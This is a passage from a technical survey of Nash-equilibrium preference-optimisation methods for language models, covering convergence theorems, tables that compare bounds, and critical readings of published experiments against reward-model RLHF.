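Chen and colleagues prove that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly in the last iterate without regularisation. Their theorem requires ηL < 1/2 and an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. If there are many equilibria, the policy approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Under the same positive-probability condition, exact resets lead to the same policy if training starts at the reference, and so does the regularised equilibrium as τ goes to zero.

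The theorem describes a burn-in phase followed by linear convergence. Burn-in can be long because a response in the equilibrium's support may have become extremely rare. Each step changes a response's log-probability by at most about ηL, so recovery from a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes dozens of steps even at the largest margin, and far more at a small one. Meanwhile, the common responses can look balanced among themselves, and the divergence barely changes. As their main technical step, Chen and colleagues measure progress in this phase by the growth of the rare response's log-probability.

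The second phase begins roughly when the divergence falls below p, the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. The divergence then shrinks at a rate of order η²p³C² per step. The constant C compares a policy's distance from the equilibria with the largest margin by which any response beats or loses to that policy. C is small if there are policies far from equilibrium against which every response wins close to half the time.

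In the three-response game, p is 1/6 and C is 0.15. The uniform policy's divergence of 0.0872 is below p, so there is no burn-in. At η = 1, the guaranteed rate is of order 0.0001 per step, about a hundred times slower than the actual rate of 1%. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020) had exp(−3 log|Y|/p) in place of p³, which for this game is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.005.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on random matrices with 10 responses and on a small neural network with 100 responses. In the tabular games, the method converged linearly on every matrix, while the regularised methods levelled off at a gap that depended on τ. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge at all, perhaps because each inner optimisation had only 10 steps. They constructed most of these matrices by choosing some policies and then generating preferences under which those policies are equilibria, so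 the condition on the equilibrium usually held by design. They lacked the computing resources to test the method on a language model.

### Why language models are unlikely to meet the condition

If an equilibrium gives every response positive probability, every response wins exactly half the time against it. For a language model, these responses include empty answers, wrong answers to arithmetic questions and random strings of tokens. Each of them would have to do as well against the equilibrium policy as the policy's best answers do. Restricting the set to fluent, relevant texts does not help much, since some of those are still worse than others.

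The condition can easily fail even without bad answers. Suppose the margins between responses are random and independent, each as likely to favour one side as the other. With an even number of responses, subtracting 1/2 from every entry of the preference matrix almost always gives an invertible matrix, so no policy can make all the win rates equal. With an odd number n, one set of weights does so, up to scaling, but the weights must all have the same sign to be probabilities. All 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely and only two have matching signs throughout, so the chance is 2^(1−n). For 11 responses, that is about one in a thousand.

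COMAL's theorem has the same requirement. Wei and colleagues' older result instead requires a unique equilibrium. An equilibrium that uses interchangeable paraphrases is not unique. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover every preference matrix. When the condition fails, the method loses its guarantee but may still converge. For instance, if one response beats all the others, optimistic multiplicative weights moves toward it.

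### How the method can be both fast and arbitrarily slow

In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024), Cai, Farina and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, last-iterate convergence must be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods that includes optimistic multiplicative weights, even when each player has only two actions.

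The two results are compatible because the linear rate that Chen and colleagues prove for a given game depends on that game's p and C. These can be arbitrarily close to zero as games vary, so no single rate works for all games. Cai and colleagues show that, after any fixed number of steps, some game will still be far from solved.

A variant of the three-response game illustrates this. Let A beat B by a margin of 0.3 and B beat C by 0.2 as before, but let C beat A by a tiny margin δ. The equilibrium is close to (0.4, 2δ, 0.6). From a uniform start, A gains probability and B loses nearly all of its own. C then overtakes A, but its log-probability relative to A's rises by only ηδ per step. B would do well against a policy that mostly answers C, but its log-probability has been falling the whole time and has to recover all of that loss.

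With δ = 0.001 and η = 1, a rough calculation shows B's probability falling below 10⁻⁸⁰. After nearly 4,000 steps, the policy answers C more than 90% of the time and loses about 66% of comparisons to a rival that answers B, whereas the uniform policy it started from lost only 60% to its strongest rival. With δ = 0.0001, the same happens after nearly 40,000 steps. For any length of training, there is a δ that makes the policy worst at the final step.

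The cause is memory, as Cai and colleagues' title suggests. Without a KL penalty, a log-probability is a running total of every past win rate, so old losses count as much as recent ones. Regularised updates multiply that total by 1 − ητ at each step, so the influence of old results gradually fades. This is why small-τ methods have a guarantee that holds for every game. With three responses, for example, the 1,100 iterations of Nash Mirror Prox are enough for an exploitability of 0.01 at any δ. However, each tenfold gain in accuracy takes these methods at least ten times as many iterations. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs only a fixed number of extra iterations per tenfold gain, but that number depends on the game, and nobody can calculate it for a language model.

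### Whether to remove the pull

All of these guarantees concern the preference function used in training. A learned preference model is least reliable on responses that the reference policy almost never generates, which was one reason for the KL penalty. The bound on the bias is also largest for those responses, so removing the bias can have the most effect where the preference model is least reliable.

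Suppose the three-response game has a fourth response D, nonsense that people would reject 95% of the time. The preference model wrongly gives D a 60% chance of beating each of A, B and C, and the reference policy gives it probability 10⁻⁶. Under this preference model, the unregularised equilibrium is to answer D every time. In the regularised game, the odds of D are about 10⁻⁶ × exp(0.1/τ), so its probability is about 3 in a million at τ = 0.1, 2% at τ = 0.01 and over 99% at τ = 0.005.

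Resetting the reference only delays this. At τ = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of D by about e, so D takes over after about 14 rounds. With optimistic multiplicative weights at η = 1, D takes over after about 140 steps. The only remaining way to prevent this is to stop early.

The regularisation would hold D back just as strongly if D were a real improvement that the reference policy rarely produces, because nothing in the game distinguishes the two cases. Removing the bias therefore makes sense only if the preference function is reliable on unusual responses. The case for removing it is stronger when people judge the comparisons directly, or when engineers collect new judgements and retrain the preference model before each reset.

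In their own language-model runs, Liu and colleagues reset the reference cautiously. They trained for 12 iterations first, and after the reset they raised 1/η, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, from 0.002 to 0.01 to keep training stable. Iterative IPO, which had no fixed reference in these runs, improved fastest at first but fell behind as its answers rapidly grew longer. The same preference model supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so the evaluation could not show whether the other methods were also exploiting its errors.

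## What the convergence guarantees promise and what they assume

The theorems in the previous sections are easy to confuse because they differ in whether they concern the regularised or the original game, and in whether they cover the newest policy or only an average. The table states them in one notation. D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy, which is log|Y| when the starting policy is uniform over |Y| responses.

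| Method | What shrinks | Bound after T steps | Policy | Effect of more responses | Noisy win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent without KL payment (SPO, SPPO) | duality gap, original game | order √(D/T) | average | logarithmic, through D | no result |
| MTPO, single turn | KL, regularised game | 32Q²/(τ²(T+1)) | last | Q grows with the log of the rarest response's probability | no result |
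| INPO | KL, regularised game | 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) | last | none if the policy stays near the reference | no result |
| Nash-MD | KL, regularised game | 8/(τ²(T+1)) | last | none | no result |
| MPO, one round | KL, regularised game | start × (1+ητ)^(−T) | last | none | no result |
| EGPO | KL, regularised game | start × (1−ητ)^T | last | lowers the largest allowed η | floor of order σ²/τ |
| Nash Mirror Prox | KL, regularised game | (1+ητ)^(−T)/(2τ) | last | none | floor set by the inner solver's error |
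| MPO or COMAL with resets | KL, original game | no rate | last | unknown | COMAL tolerates errors that shrink fast enough |
| Optimistic weights (ONPO) | duality gap, original game | order D/T | average | logarithmic, through D | no result |
| Optimistic weights, equilibrium with full support | KL, original game | linear after a burn-in | last | at least cubic slowdown | no result |

Online IPO and IPO-MD are missing because Calandriello and colleagues show where the updates stop but prove no rate.

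### Why the published tables disagree

Zhou and colleagues, Tiapkin and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues each print a comparison like this one, but their entries conflict. For one round of MPO, Zhou and colleagues give a shrinkage factor of 1+ητ per step, while Tiapkin and colleagues give 1+τ². These agree if η = τ, but MPO's largest allowed step size gives a factor of at least 1+4τ². The last section described the conflict over MPO's rate in the original game. Tiapkin and colleagues are also inconsistent about that game, listing MPO's convergence as asymptotic but writing in their text that it has no guarantee.

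Another conflict is that Tiapkin and colleagues list a rate for EGPO twice as fast as Zhou and colleagues' theorem supports. Tiapkin and colleagues measure speed per call to the preference model, and their table lists one full shrinkage factor per call, although EGPO makes two calls per iteration.

Two of the tables each list the same update under two names. Zhou and colleagues list only average-iterate convergence for mirror descent in the regularised game but last-iterate convergence for INPO, although the exact updates are identical. Chen and colleagues do the same with ONPO and optimistic multiplicative weights, which use the same tabular rule but train a network differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove a linear last-iterate rate for ONPO when the equilibrium is unique, a result missing from all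 three tables.

The paper's average-iterate bound for ONPO, printed as 4√D/T, also needs a correction. The usual argument gives a bound of order D/T, without the square root. Suppose there are only two responses, X always beats Y, and X starts with probability e^(−139), like the 200-token answer in the section on mirror descent. At the paper's step size of 1/2, each step adds 1/4 to X's log-odds. After 278 steps X still has probability of about e^(−70), so the average policy almost never gives it. The duality gap is then 1, but the printed bound is 0.17. With three responses the difference hardly matters, since D is about 1.1.

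### The bounds in the three-response game

The table uses τ = 0.1, a uniform start and a target KL divergence of 10⁻⁶ from the regularised equilibrium. It compares the number of steps each theorem guarantees will be enough with the number the method actually needs. The latter comes from linearising each update near the equilibrium, at the step size its theorem uses. The column for 1,000 responses assumes the same starting divergence, 0.0495.

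| Method | Guaranteed, 3 responses | Guaranteed, 1,000 responses | Actual, 3 responses | Sets of win rates per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 800 million | 800 million | about 380 | 1 |
| MPO, one round | 276 | 276 | about 140 | 1 |
| EGPO | 762 | 216,000 | about 380 | 2 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 85 | 85 | about 27 | 2 |

These are worst-case bounds, and Nash-MD's is about two million times the actual divergence here. Munos and colleagues allow for an overshoot of 2η² at every step, but the true overshoot near this equilibrium is far smaller, so the divergence eventually falls like 1/T² instead of 1/T.

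The growth of EGPO's bound to 216,000 comes from the proof. Cen and colleagues' theorem for the same update allows η = 1/(1+τ) for any number of responses, which gives a bound of 114 iterations. At η = 1, EGPO needs about 48. Nash Mirror Prox's bound of 85 is also slightly pessimistic because it assumes a starting divergence of 1/(2τ) = 5. With the true starting value, the bound would be 60. The guaranteed columns are therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

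The term "query" in these papers is also easy to misread. Tiapkin and colleagues call N the number of preference queries, but each query returns the expected win rate of every response against the current opponent, while a human label is one noisy comparison of two responses. In criticising SPPO, Zhang and colleagues note in their ONPO paper that, by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single response's win rate to within 0.1 requires more than 100 comparisons. For 95% confidence, it requires 185.

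EGPO is the one method whose theorem translates directly into labels. With n verdicts per win rate, its noise floor in this game is about 22/n, so a floor of 10⁻⁶ takes 22 million verdicts per response in each update. Over 762 iterations with three responses, that comes to about 10¹¹ verdicts. (The proof is loose here too, as the section on EGPO explained, so the true requirement is probably much lower.)

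### INPO and the distance from the reference

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turn regularised mirror descent into a regression on single comparisons. Their method, INPO, starts at the reference policy and repeats three operations:

1. Sample n pairs of responses from the current policy π_t.
2. Ask the judge for the winner of each pair.
3. Fit the next policy to those verdicts.

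The loss given in the last section for the third operation works, like online IPO's, because least squares averages the verdicts into win rates against π_t if the pairs come from π_t. With enough pairs, the fit therefore reproduces the exact mirror-descent step, and INPO doesn't have to estimate each response's win rate separately.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish *planning*, where the algorithm knows the win rates, from *learning*, where it can only ask for comparisons. Their convergence theorems cover planning. For the last iterate they assume that |log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )| never exceeds some B during training, and with C = max(Bτ, 1) they prove

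KL(π_τ*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) + 8η²C²

The step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)) then give the bound in the table. With C = 1, the running example needs 3.2 billion steps, four times as many as Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the assumption about B and that doing so is not straightforward.

That objection seems too strong for exact updates. If training starts at the reference and ητ is at most 1, log(π/π_ref) never varies by more than 1/τ across responses, as shown in the section on mirror descent. Since each policy's probabilities sum to one, the log-ratio is non-negative for at least one response and non-positive for at least one, so B = 1/τ is enough and C is 1.

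The objection applies to a trained network because the regression constrains the log-ratio only on sampled responses, and updating the shared parameters can change it by any amount on the others. An engineer can measure the log-ratio on samples but not on responses that training never generates. The small number of steps is a bigger obstacle. The ONPO paper gives three as a typical number of iterations in practice. After three steps at τ = 0.1, INPO's theorem guarantees only a divergence below 800, although the starting policy's divergence is already at most 5.

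### From exact games to training runs

The theorems assume that every response to every prompt has its own parameter and that each prompt's game is updated at all T steps. In practice, training may use each prompt only a few times. Zhou and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, so each prompt came up about 10 times, far fewer than the 85 or 762 iterations in the bounds. Training relies on updates for one prompt also improving the responses to others, which theorems about separate games cannot establish. Zhou and colleagues list the tabular setting as a limitation and suggest studying log-linear policies. Tiapkin and colleagues' revised guarantee covers shared parameters but assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which nobody has checked for a language model.

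EGPO's theorem assumes that errors are independent across responses and average to zero. EGPO's own sampling violates independence, since it compares both responses in a pair with the same third response, and an unusually weak third response makes both look better. This is harmless because the proof uses only the size of the largest error, which can be bounded without independence. The zero-average assumption does matter, because a judge that systematically favours long answers shifts the win rates in the same direction at every step, and taking more samples does not remove the shift. The method then converges to the equilibrium of the game defined by the judge's preferences.

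The quality of that equilibrium depends on where the judge errs. If each of the judge's probabilities is within ε of the truth, an exact equilibrium of its unregularised game loses at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of true comparisons to any rival. A low average error does not guarantee this bound. In the earlier example with a nonsense response D, the judge is wrong only about D, which the reference policy generates once in a million answers. The judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy is 0.0008, an excellent validation score, yet the equilibrium of its unregularised game is to answer D every time.

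Most of the theorems also assume that an inner problem is solved exactly at each step. EGPO's single-step form avoids this, but only for tabular policies. Tiapkin and colleagues allow an error of ε̄ in the log-probabilities and show that the regularised exploitability then falls to 4√ε̄/τ. To get this below 0.01 at τ = 0.1, the inner solver's log-probabilities must be accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Under their batch-size formula, that takes roughly 10¹⁵ samples per gradient step, even with three responses.

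### Responses that sampling never finds

A tabular update raises the probability of a good response however rare it is. A trainer that learns from samples has to generate the response first. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, published in June 2026, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters for INPO. They construct a game in which, with n pairs per round and

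4n(T+1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

the duality gap stays above a constant in all T rounds with probability at least 1−δ. At τ = 0.1 the condition is almost impossible to meet, so the result has no force. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it holds for up to 900 million pairs.

A simple case shows how an exponential can arise. Suppose response X always beats every other response, the others tie, and the reference policy gives X probability e^(−1/(4τ)). In the regularised equilibrium, X's log-odds are 1/(2τ) higher than under the reference, so X becomes by far the most common response. At τ = 0.01, the reference generates X about once in 70 billion attempts. Mirror descent with exact win rates finds X easily, but INPO is very unlikely to sample it, and without a sample the loss contains no information about X.

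Nan and colleagues propose an algorithm called ENPO that searches for such responses deliberately. It keeps a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to act as an opponent that exposes poorly covered parts of the game. Each round works as follows:

1. Collect pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimate each response's win rate against the current policy.
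2. Fit the next policy to the mirror-descent target on the data from all rounds so far, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping its own recent responses likely.
3. Choose a new explorer by maximising over opponent policies.

The extra term in the fit is the opposite of the one in an earlier exploratory version of DPO, which relied on optimism. Here the term keeps the policy stable, and the explorer does the searching.

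Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret bound has no exponential dependence on 1/τ. Ye and colleagues had already avoided that dependence in 2024, with regret of order √T, but their method must fit an explicit preference model and solve a minimax problem. A second variant, BENPO, reduces the regret to order log T using additional optimisation subroutines.

These results cover learning from comparisons, which the planning theorems leave out. They still assume that a finite set of policies contains the equilibrium and nearly every mirror-descent update, and that log-ratios between policies are at most a constant divided by τ. Choosing the explorer exactly is also infeasible for a language model, so the practical version, DENPO, uses a surrogate for that step. Nan and colleagues report that DENPO did better than the RLHF and Nash baselines in experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the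 same amount of compute.

### Solving the game over sampled responses

Another way to close the gap is to shrink the game until the theory fits. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model's weights alone and compute an equilibrium separately for each prompt, when a user asks for an answer. Their September 2026 paper describes two algorithms. *Best-of-Nash* draws N responses from the reference model, has a judge compare every pair, solves a linear program for the equilibrium of the resulting N × N game, and samples its answer from that equilibrium. *Nash Mirror Descent* replaces the linear program with the optimistic update of ONPO, starting from equal weights on all N responses. (It has no mixture with the reference policy, so it is not closely related to Nash-MD.)

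Several of the assumptions above now hold exactly. The set of responses is finite, each response has its own probability, and a win rate is a sum over N known entries. Averaging is no longer a problem either, because the average policy is a list of N numbers instead of a collection of stored models.

The guarantees still depend on the judge's accuracy and on the chance that the sample misses something important. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference model π_ref. Hosseini and colleagues define the coverage K as the largest value, over all policies π, of the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) for responses y drawn from π. A policy that always gives the response rarest under π_ref attains this maximum, so K is one divided by that response's probability under π_ref. If N is at least 4K log(2/ε), the duality gap in the true game is at most 3εK for Best-of-Nash. For Nash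 Mirror Descent, it is at most 5εK with η = 1/2 and (2 log N + 1/2)/(εK) updates, rounded up.

In the three-response game with a uniform reference, K is 3. With a judge at ε = 0.02, 56 samples are needed, and Best-of-Nash has a gap bound of 0.18. Nash Mirror Descent needs 143 updates for a bound of 0.30. Both methods require 1,540 judge comparisons, so at this size Nash Mirror Descent avoids only the linear program, which is probably a small part of the work.

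The guarantee weakens when a response is rare. If the reference gives C a probability of only 0.01, there is a 57% chance that 56 samples contain no C. The sampled game then consists of A and B, the algorithm answers A, and a rival that answers C wins 60% of comparisons. For the 200-token answer with probability e^(−139), K is above 10⁶⁰, which makes both the required number of samples and the bound on the gap too large to be useful. Hosseini and colleagues also construct games in which no algorithm can do better than order εK, so a better proof would not help. A more useful guarantee would have to consider only rivals that give plausible answers, rather than every possible text.

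Their experiments suggest that the methods work much better than these bounds guarantee. On the preference datasets TL;DR, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, both algorithms improved substantially on the base model, and on TL;DR they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. Nash Mirror Descent's results changed little with the weight on its KL term, which in this method is the inverse step size. With N = 56, however, each answer takes 56 generations and 1,540 comparisons, whereas a fine-tuned model needs one generation.

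## Equilibrium methods compared with reward-model RLHF

In most published tests, the best models trained toward a Nash equilibrium beat models trained on a reward model, sometimes by a wide margin. But the tests are small, and the methods also differ in tuning, length of training and the model that supplies the feedback. Knowing when theory predicts an advantage helps in judging how much of the margin comes from training toward the equilibrium.

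### When the two should differ

If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the response with the highest score beats every other response more than half the time. Always giving that response is then the only equilibrium of the unregularised game, and it is also the policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty.

With a KL penalty, both policies still favour that response, but the same τ keeps the RLHF policy less close to the reference than the equilibrium policy, as the comparison of DPO with IPO showed. A fair test therefore requires tuning τ separately for each method or comparing models at the same distance from the reference.

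Munos and colleagues show that the reward-model and equilibrium objectives can lead to different policies even under exact Bradley-Terry preferences if the model cannot represent every policy. In their example, three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and the model has to give the first response twice the probability of the second. The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) then has the highest average score, but always giving the third response beats it 50.5% of the time. The results differ because a score difference is the log-odds of a win, which has no upper limit, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A neural network's shared parameters also limit which policies it can represent, though less simply than in this example.

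Equilibrium methods and RLHF can also favor different responses when preferences contain no cycle but do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. X is the equilibrium because it beats both alternatives. A reward model fitted to uniformly sampled pairs ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 53% for X and 63% for Y if a response compared with itself counts as 50%, so RLHF favors Y.

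When preferences form a cycle, any policy that always gives the same answer has a rival that beats it. In the three-response game, the reward model fitted to uniform data favours A, which loses 60% of comparisons to C. A direct contest with the equilibrium, (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), would not reveal this weakness, because every response wins exactly half the time against it. Always answering A even wins 52.2% of the time against the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1, although its exploitability is 0.1 and the regularised equilibrium's is only 0.022. To test for the advantage predicted by theory, researchers would have to train a new rival against each finished model and compare how badly the models lose.

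A large win over an RLHF model is not evidence of cyclic preferences. An exact equilibrium policy of the unregularised game beats an opponent more than half the time only if the opponent sometimes gives responses that lose to it, which the equilibrium policy itself never gives. A win rate of 70 or 80% therefore suggests that the RLHF model often gave answers that were worse by the judge's standard.

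### Three groups of raters

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than a reward model does. They imagine three types of rater and three responses. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, each of these preferences holds in two thirds of comparisons, and the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3.

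If type 1 is slightly rarer, at 31.3% of raters with 34.3% for each of the others, the equilibrium moves only a little, to (0.343, 0.343, 0.313). A reward model fitted to uniform data then gives y₁ a slightly higher score than the others, so without a KL penalty the RLHF policy answers y₁ every time. If type 1 is slightly more common instead, the policy always answers y₂.

The KL penalty reduces this jump. In the first case, y₁ leads y₃ by only about 0.02 in score. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, RLHF then gives about (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), which is close to the equilibrium. At τ = 0.001, it chooses y₁ almost every time. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weakly regularised RLHF than against RLHF in general.

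The equilibrium also does not represent groups in proportion to their size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) derives the equilibrium for three groups of raters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. If the groups make up 45%, 30% and 25% of raters, the paper's formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. C is therefore four times as likely to appear as B, even though more raters rank B first.

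If the first group grows to 51%, A beats both other responses and the equilibrium answers A every time. The other 49% then never see their first choice. The equilibrium protects a model against losing a majority of comparisons, which is a different aim from giving every group a share of the answers. (Social-choice theorists know the same rule as a *maximal lottery*.)

### How often preferences cycle

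Munos and colleagues cite research on whether individual people have cyclic preferences, going back to Amos Tversky's work in 1969. Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in language models' judgments, including *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025).

Pásztor and colleagues then measured cycles in their own preference function. They built it from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one Bradley-Terry reward model for each attribute. The preference for answer A over answer B is the share of the five models that rate A at least as good as B, counting lower complexity and lower verbosity as better.

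One experiment compared every pair among 20 answers to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, and drew an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one. The arrows formed at least one cycle for 57% of prompts and almost 19 million cycles in total.

This is weak evidence about people, because the voters are attributes, which the researchers chose to weight equally. Some attributes naturally conflict, since a more helpful answer is often longer. The reward models are also inaccurate, so some cycles probably come from their errors. The verbosity model agreed with held-out ratings 78% of the time, but the other four agreed only 59 to 65% of the time.

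The 57% figure is also not high for 20 answers and five voters. If the voters ranked the answers independently at random, about 7% of all triples would be cyclic, or roughly 79 triples per prompt, and almost every prompt would contain a cycle. The total of 19 million cycles is misleading too, because a single set of 20 answers can contain very many overlapping cycles. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles, and only 2.5% had a thousand or more.

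Cycles matter for the choice of method only if they involve the best answers. If one answer beats the other 19, it is the equilibrium, even if there are cycles among the rest. The 57% figure includes such prompts.

Whole models can also form cycles. Munos and colleagues' summarisation test compared 14 models pairwise, with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. One model, Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0.125, beat all the others, so it is the equilibrium among the 14. Three of the other models formed a cycle, in which a Nash-EMA-PG model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time, the RLHF model beat self-play 51.1% of the time, and self-play beat the Nash-EMA-PG model 51.2% of the time. Distinguishing such small margins from chance would take roughly 10,000 comparisons per pair.

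A single score per model fits the same data poorly even where there is no cycle. The RLHF model beat the starting model in 99.0% of comparisons, and Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0.125 beat the starting model in 98.2%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates imply that Nash-MD-PG should win only about 36% of direct comparisons with the RLHF model, but it won 59.8%. Small errors in win rates so close to 100% can change this prediction substantially, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the opponent used to measure it.

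### Objections to the equilibrium as a target

Pásztor and colleagues object that the equilibrium has to randomise when no response beats all the others, which can be undesirable when an application needs consistent answers. They propose a game whose solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. A *Leader* gives a response, and a *Follower* sees it and tries to give a better one, so the Leader looks for the response that does best against its strongest reply. Without KL penalties, the solution needs no randomness.

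In the three-response game, A wins 40% of comparisons against its strongest reply, B wins 20% and C wins 30%. The Leader therefore always answers A, and the Follower replies with C. RLHF also gives A on uniform data, but its reward model ranks B first when 60% of the sampled responses are C. The Leader's answer does not depend on how the comparisons are sampled.

The deterministic Leader can guarantee winning only 40% of comparisons here, whereas the Nash equilibrium guarantees 50%. Which is better depends on the application. A person who asks the same medical question twice may be worse off with two conflicting answers, while someone who wants story ideas may prefer variety. The objection also applies only when there is no overall winner, because otherwise the Nash equilibrium need not randomise.

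Their second argument concerns users who can ask for another answer. Suppose three equally large groups have the cyclic rankings above, and a user wants the favourite of one group. Independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include that answer with probability 33% after one attempt, 56% after two and 70% after three. A Follower that always replies with the response that beats the previous one cycles through all three answers, so it gives the favourite with probability 67% by the second attempt and 100% by the third.

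In this example, though, the gain comes from not repeating an answer. Sampling from the equilibrium without replacement also succeeds with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A trained Follower could still be useful with real text, where there are too many possible answers to try them all and an improvement needs to build on the last attempt.

Pásztor and colleagues also argue that playing against an opponent that keeps changing can hinder convergence. Look-ahead methods were designed for this problem and have last-iterate guarantees in the regularised game. StackelbergGDA, the Leader-Follower algorithm, has a guarantee only for the average of its policies, and Pásztor and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence to future work. They also acknowledge that their method, like Nash learning, depends on a representative preference function.

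### Munos and colleagues' summarisation test

Munos and colleagues trained all their models from the same supervised model, which also served as the reference policy. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each game-trained model's summary to the RLHF model's.

| Training opponent | Wins over the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play, λ = 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.125 | 59.8% |
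| Mixture, λ = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference policy (λ = 1) | 14.8% |

The four Nash-EMA-PG models won between 32.0% and 51.0% of their comparisons. Five of the 12 game-trained models beat the RLHF model, three of them by less than two points. The theory doesn't obviously explain the dip at λ = 0.25, so results probably vary by several points from run to run, and the best of the 12 models is likely to look better than it is.

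Munos and colleagues warn that their test does not show that either approach is better. RLHF trained on a reward model and the other methods on a preference model, so the quality of those two models affects the result. They also used the same hyperparameters for all the game-based methods instead of tuning each one. They aimed to show that Nash learning can work in practice.

Self-play is probably the closest match to the RLHF baseline, because both use a policy gradient on the current model's own responses. They differ mainly in the feedback, since RLHF scores each response while self-play compares it with another response from the same model. The two methods nearly tied. In theory, they should do so if the judge's preferences are nearly transitive and both methods optimise equally well, but a tie is also possible with cyclic preferences.

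The poor result for training against the reference policy can also be explained without preference cycles. That model beat the reference in 94.3% of comparisons, so it could gain at most another 5.7 points. At τ = 0.008, that gain would offset the penalty for only about 7 more units of KL divergence. A weak fixed opponent therefore stops providing a useful signal, even if everyone agrees on which answers are best. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the model, so a better answer can still raise the win rate substantially.

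### Calandriello and colleagues' test

Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar test with more tuning. Their policies had 770 million parameters, and their reward and preference models had 3 billion. They trained the reward and preference models on 92,820 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They trained and tested the policies on news articles from the XSum dataset, so the reward and preference models had to generalise from Reddit posts to news.

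PaLM 2 again picked the better of two summaries. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and compared every seed of one method with every seed of the other on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these nine comparisons. SLiC, another method that trains on pairs, stops increasing the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other once the difference reaches a set margin.

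| Method | Wins over the RLHF model | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 1.2 points |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | 2.0 points |
| Online SLiC | 72.8% | 1.0 point |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 2.0 points |

These margins are well beyond the variation between seeds, but Calandriello and colleagues selected the models in a way that favoured every other method over RLHF. For the RLHF baseline, they tried six values of τ and chose one by its results against the starting model after 10,000 training steps. They then chose the settings and checkpoints of the other methods by their win rates against this fixed baseline. Those methods could train for up to 30,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000. Online IPO, with five values of τ, therefore had 75 candidates, and IPO-MD, with five values of τ and two of λ, had 150.

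The final comparison used new training runs and different prompts, which removes most of the luck in picking the best of many candidates but not the advantage of tuning against the opponent used in the final test. Munos and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage could matter, because their RLHF model did best against the starting model and still lost to Nash-MD-PG. A fairer test would give every method the same number of candidates and choose each method's best candidate by results against a separate set of opponents.

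The results for online DPO also make it hard to attribute the gains over RLHF to the equilibrium. Online DPO generally does not converge to the regularised equilibrium, yet it gained almost as much over RLHF as Nash-MD-PG did. In direct comparisons, it beat Nash-MD-PG 52.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Both methods used the preference model, the longer training schedule and the more favourable selection. Any of these could explain most of the 23 points by which their win rates against RLHF exceeded 50%.

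This control is imperfect because online DPO also responds to cycles and can settle near a regularised equilibrium with a smaller τ. Running online DPO with comparisons from the reward model would be more informative. If it still won about 73% of the time, neither the preference model nor the equilibrium could be responsible for that win rate.

Online IPO and IPO-MD gained about five points more than the other methods. However, online IPO has the same expected gradient direction as self-play, which only tied with RLHF in the earlier test. Nash-MD-PG scored at most 59.8% in the earlier paper but 72.9% in the later one. Munos and colleagues suggest that separate tuning for each algorithm may explain some of the differences. The loss and settings evidently affected these results at least as much as the choice of target.

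Both tests give early results from one task, with policies that are tiny by current standards. Calandriello and colleagues leave conversational models of more than 100 billion parameters to future work. They also ask their judge only which summary is better, so any preference it has for longer or more detailed summaries could affect the win rates.

### A test with a collapsed baseline

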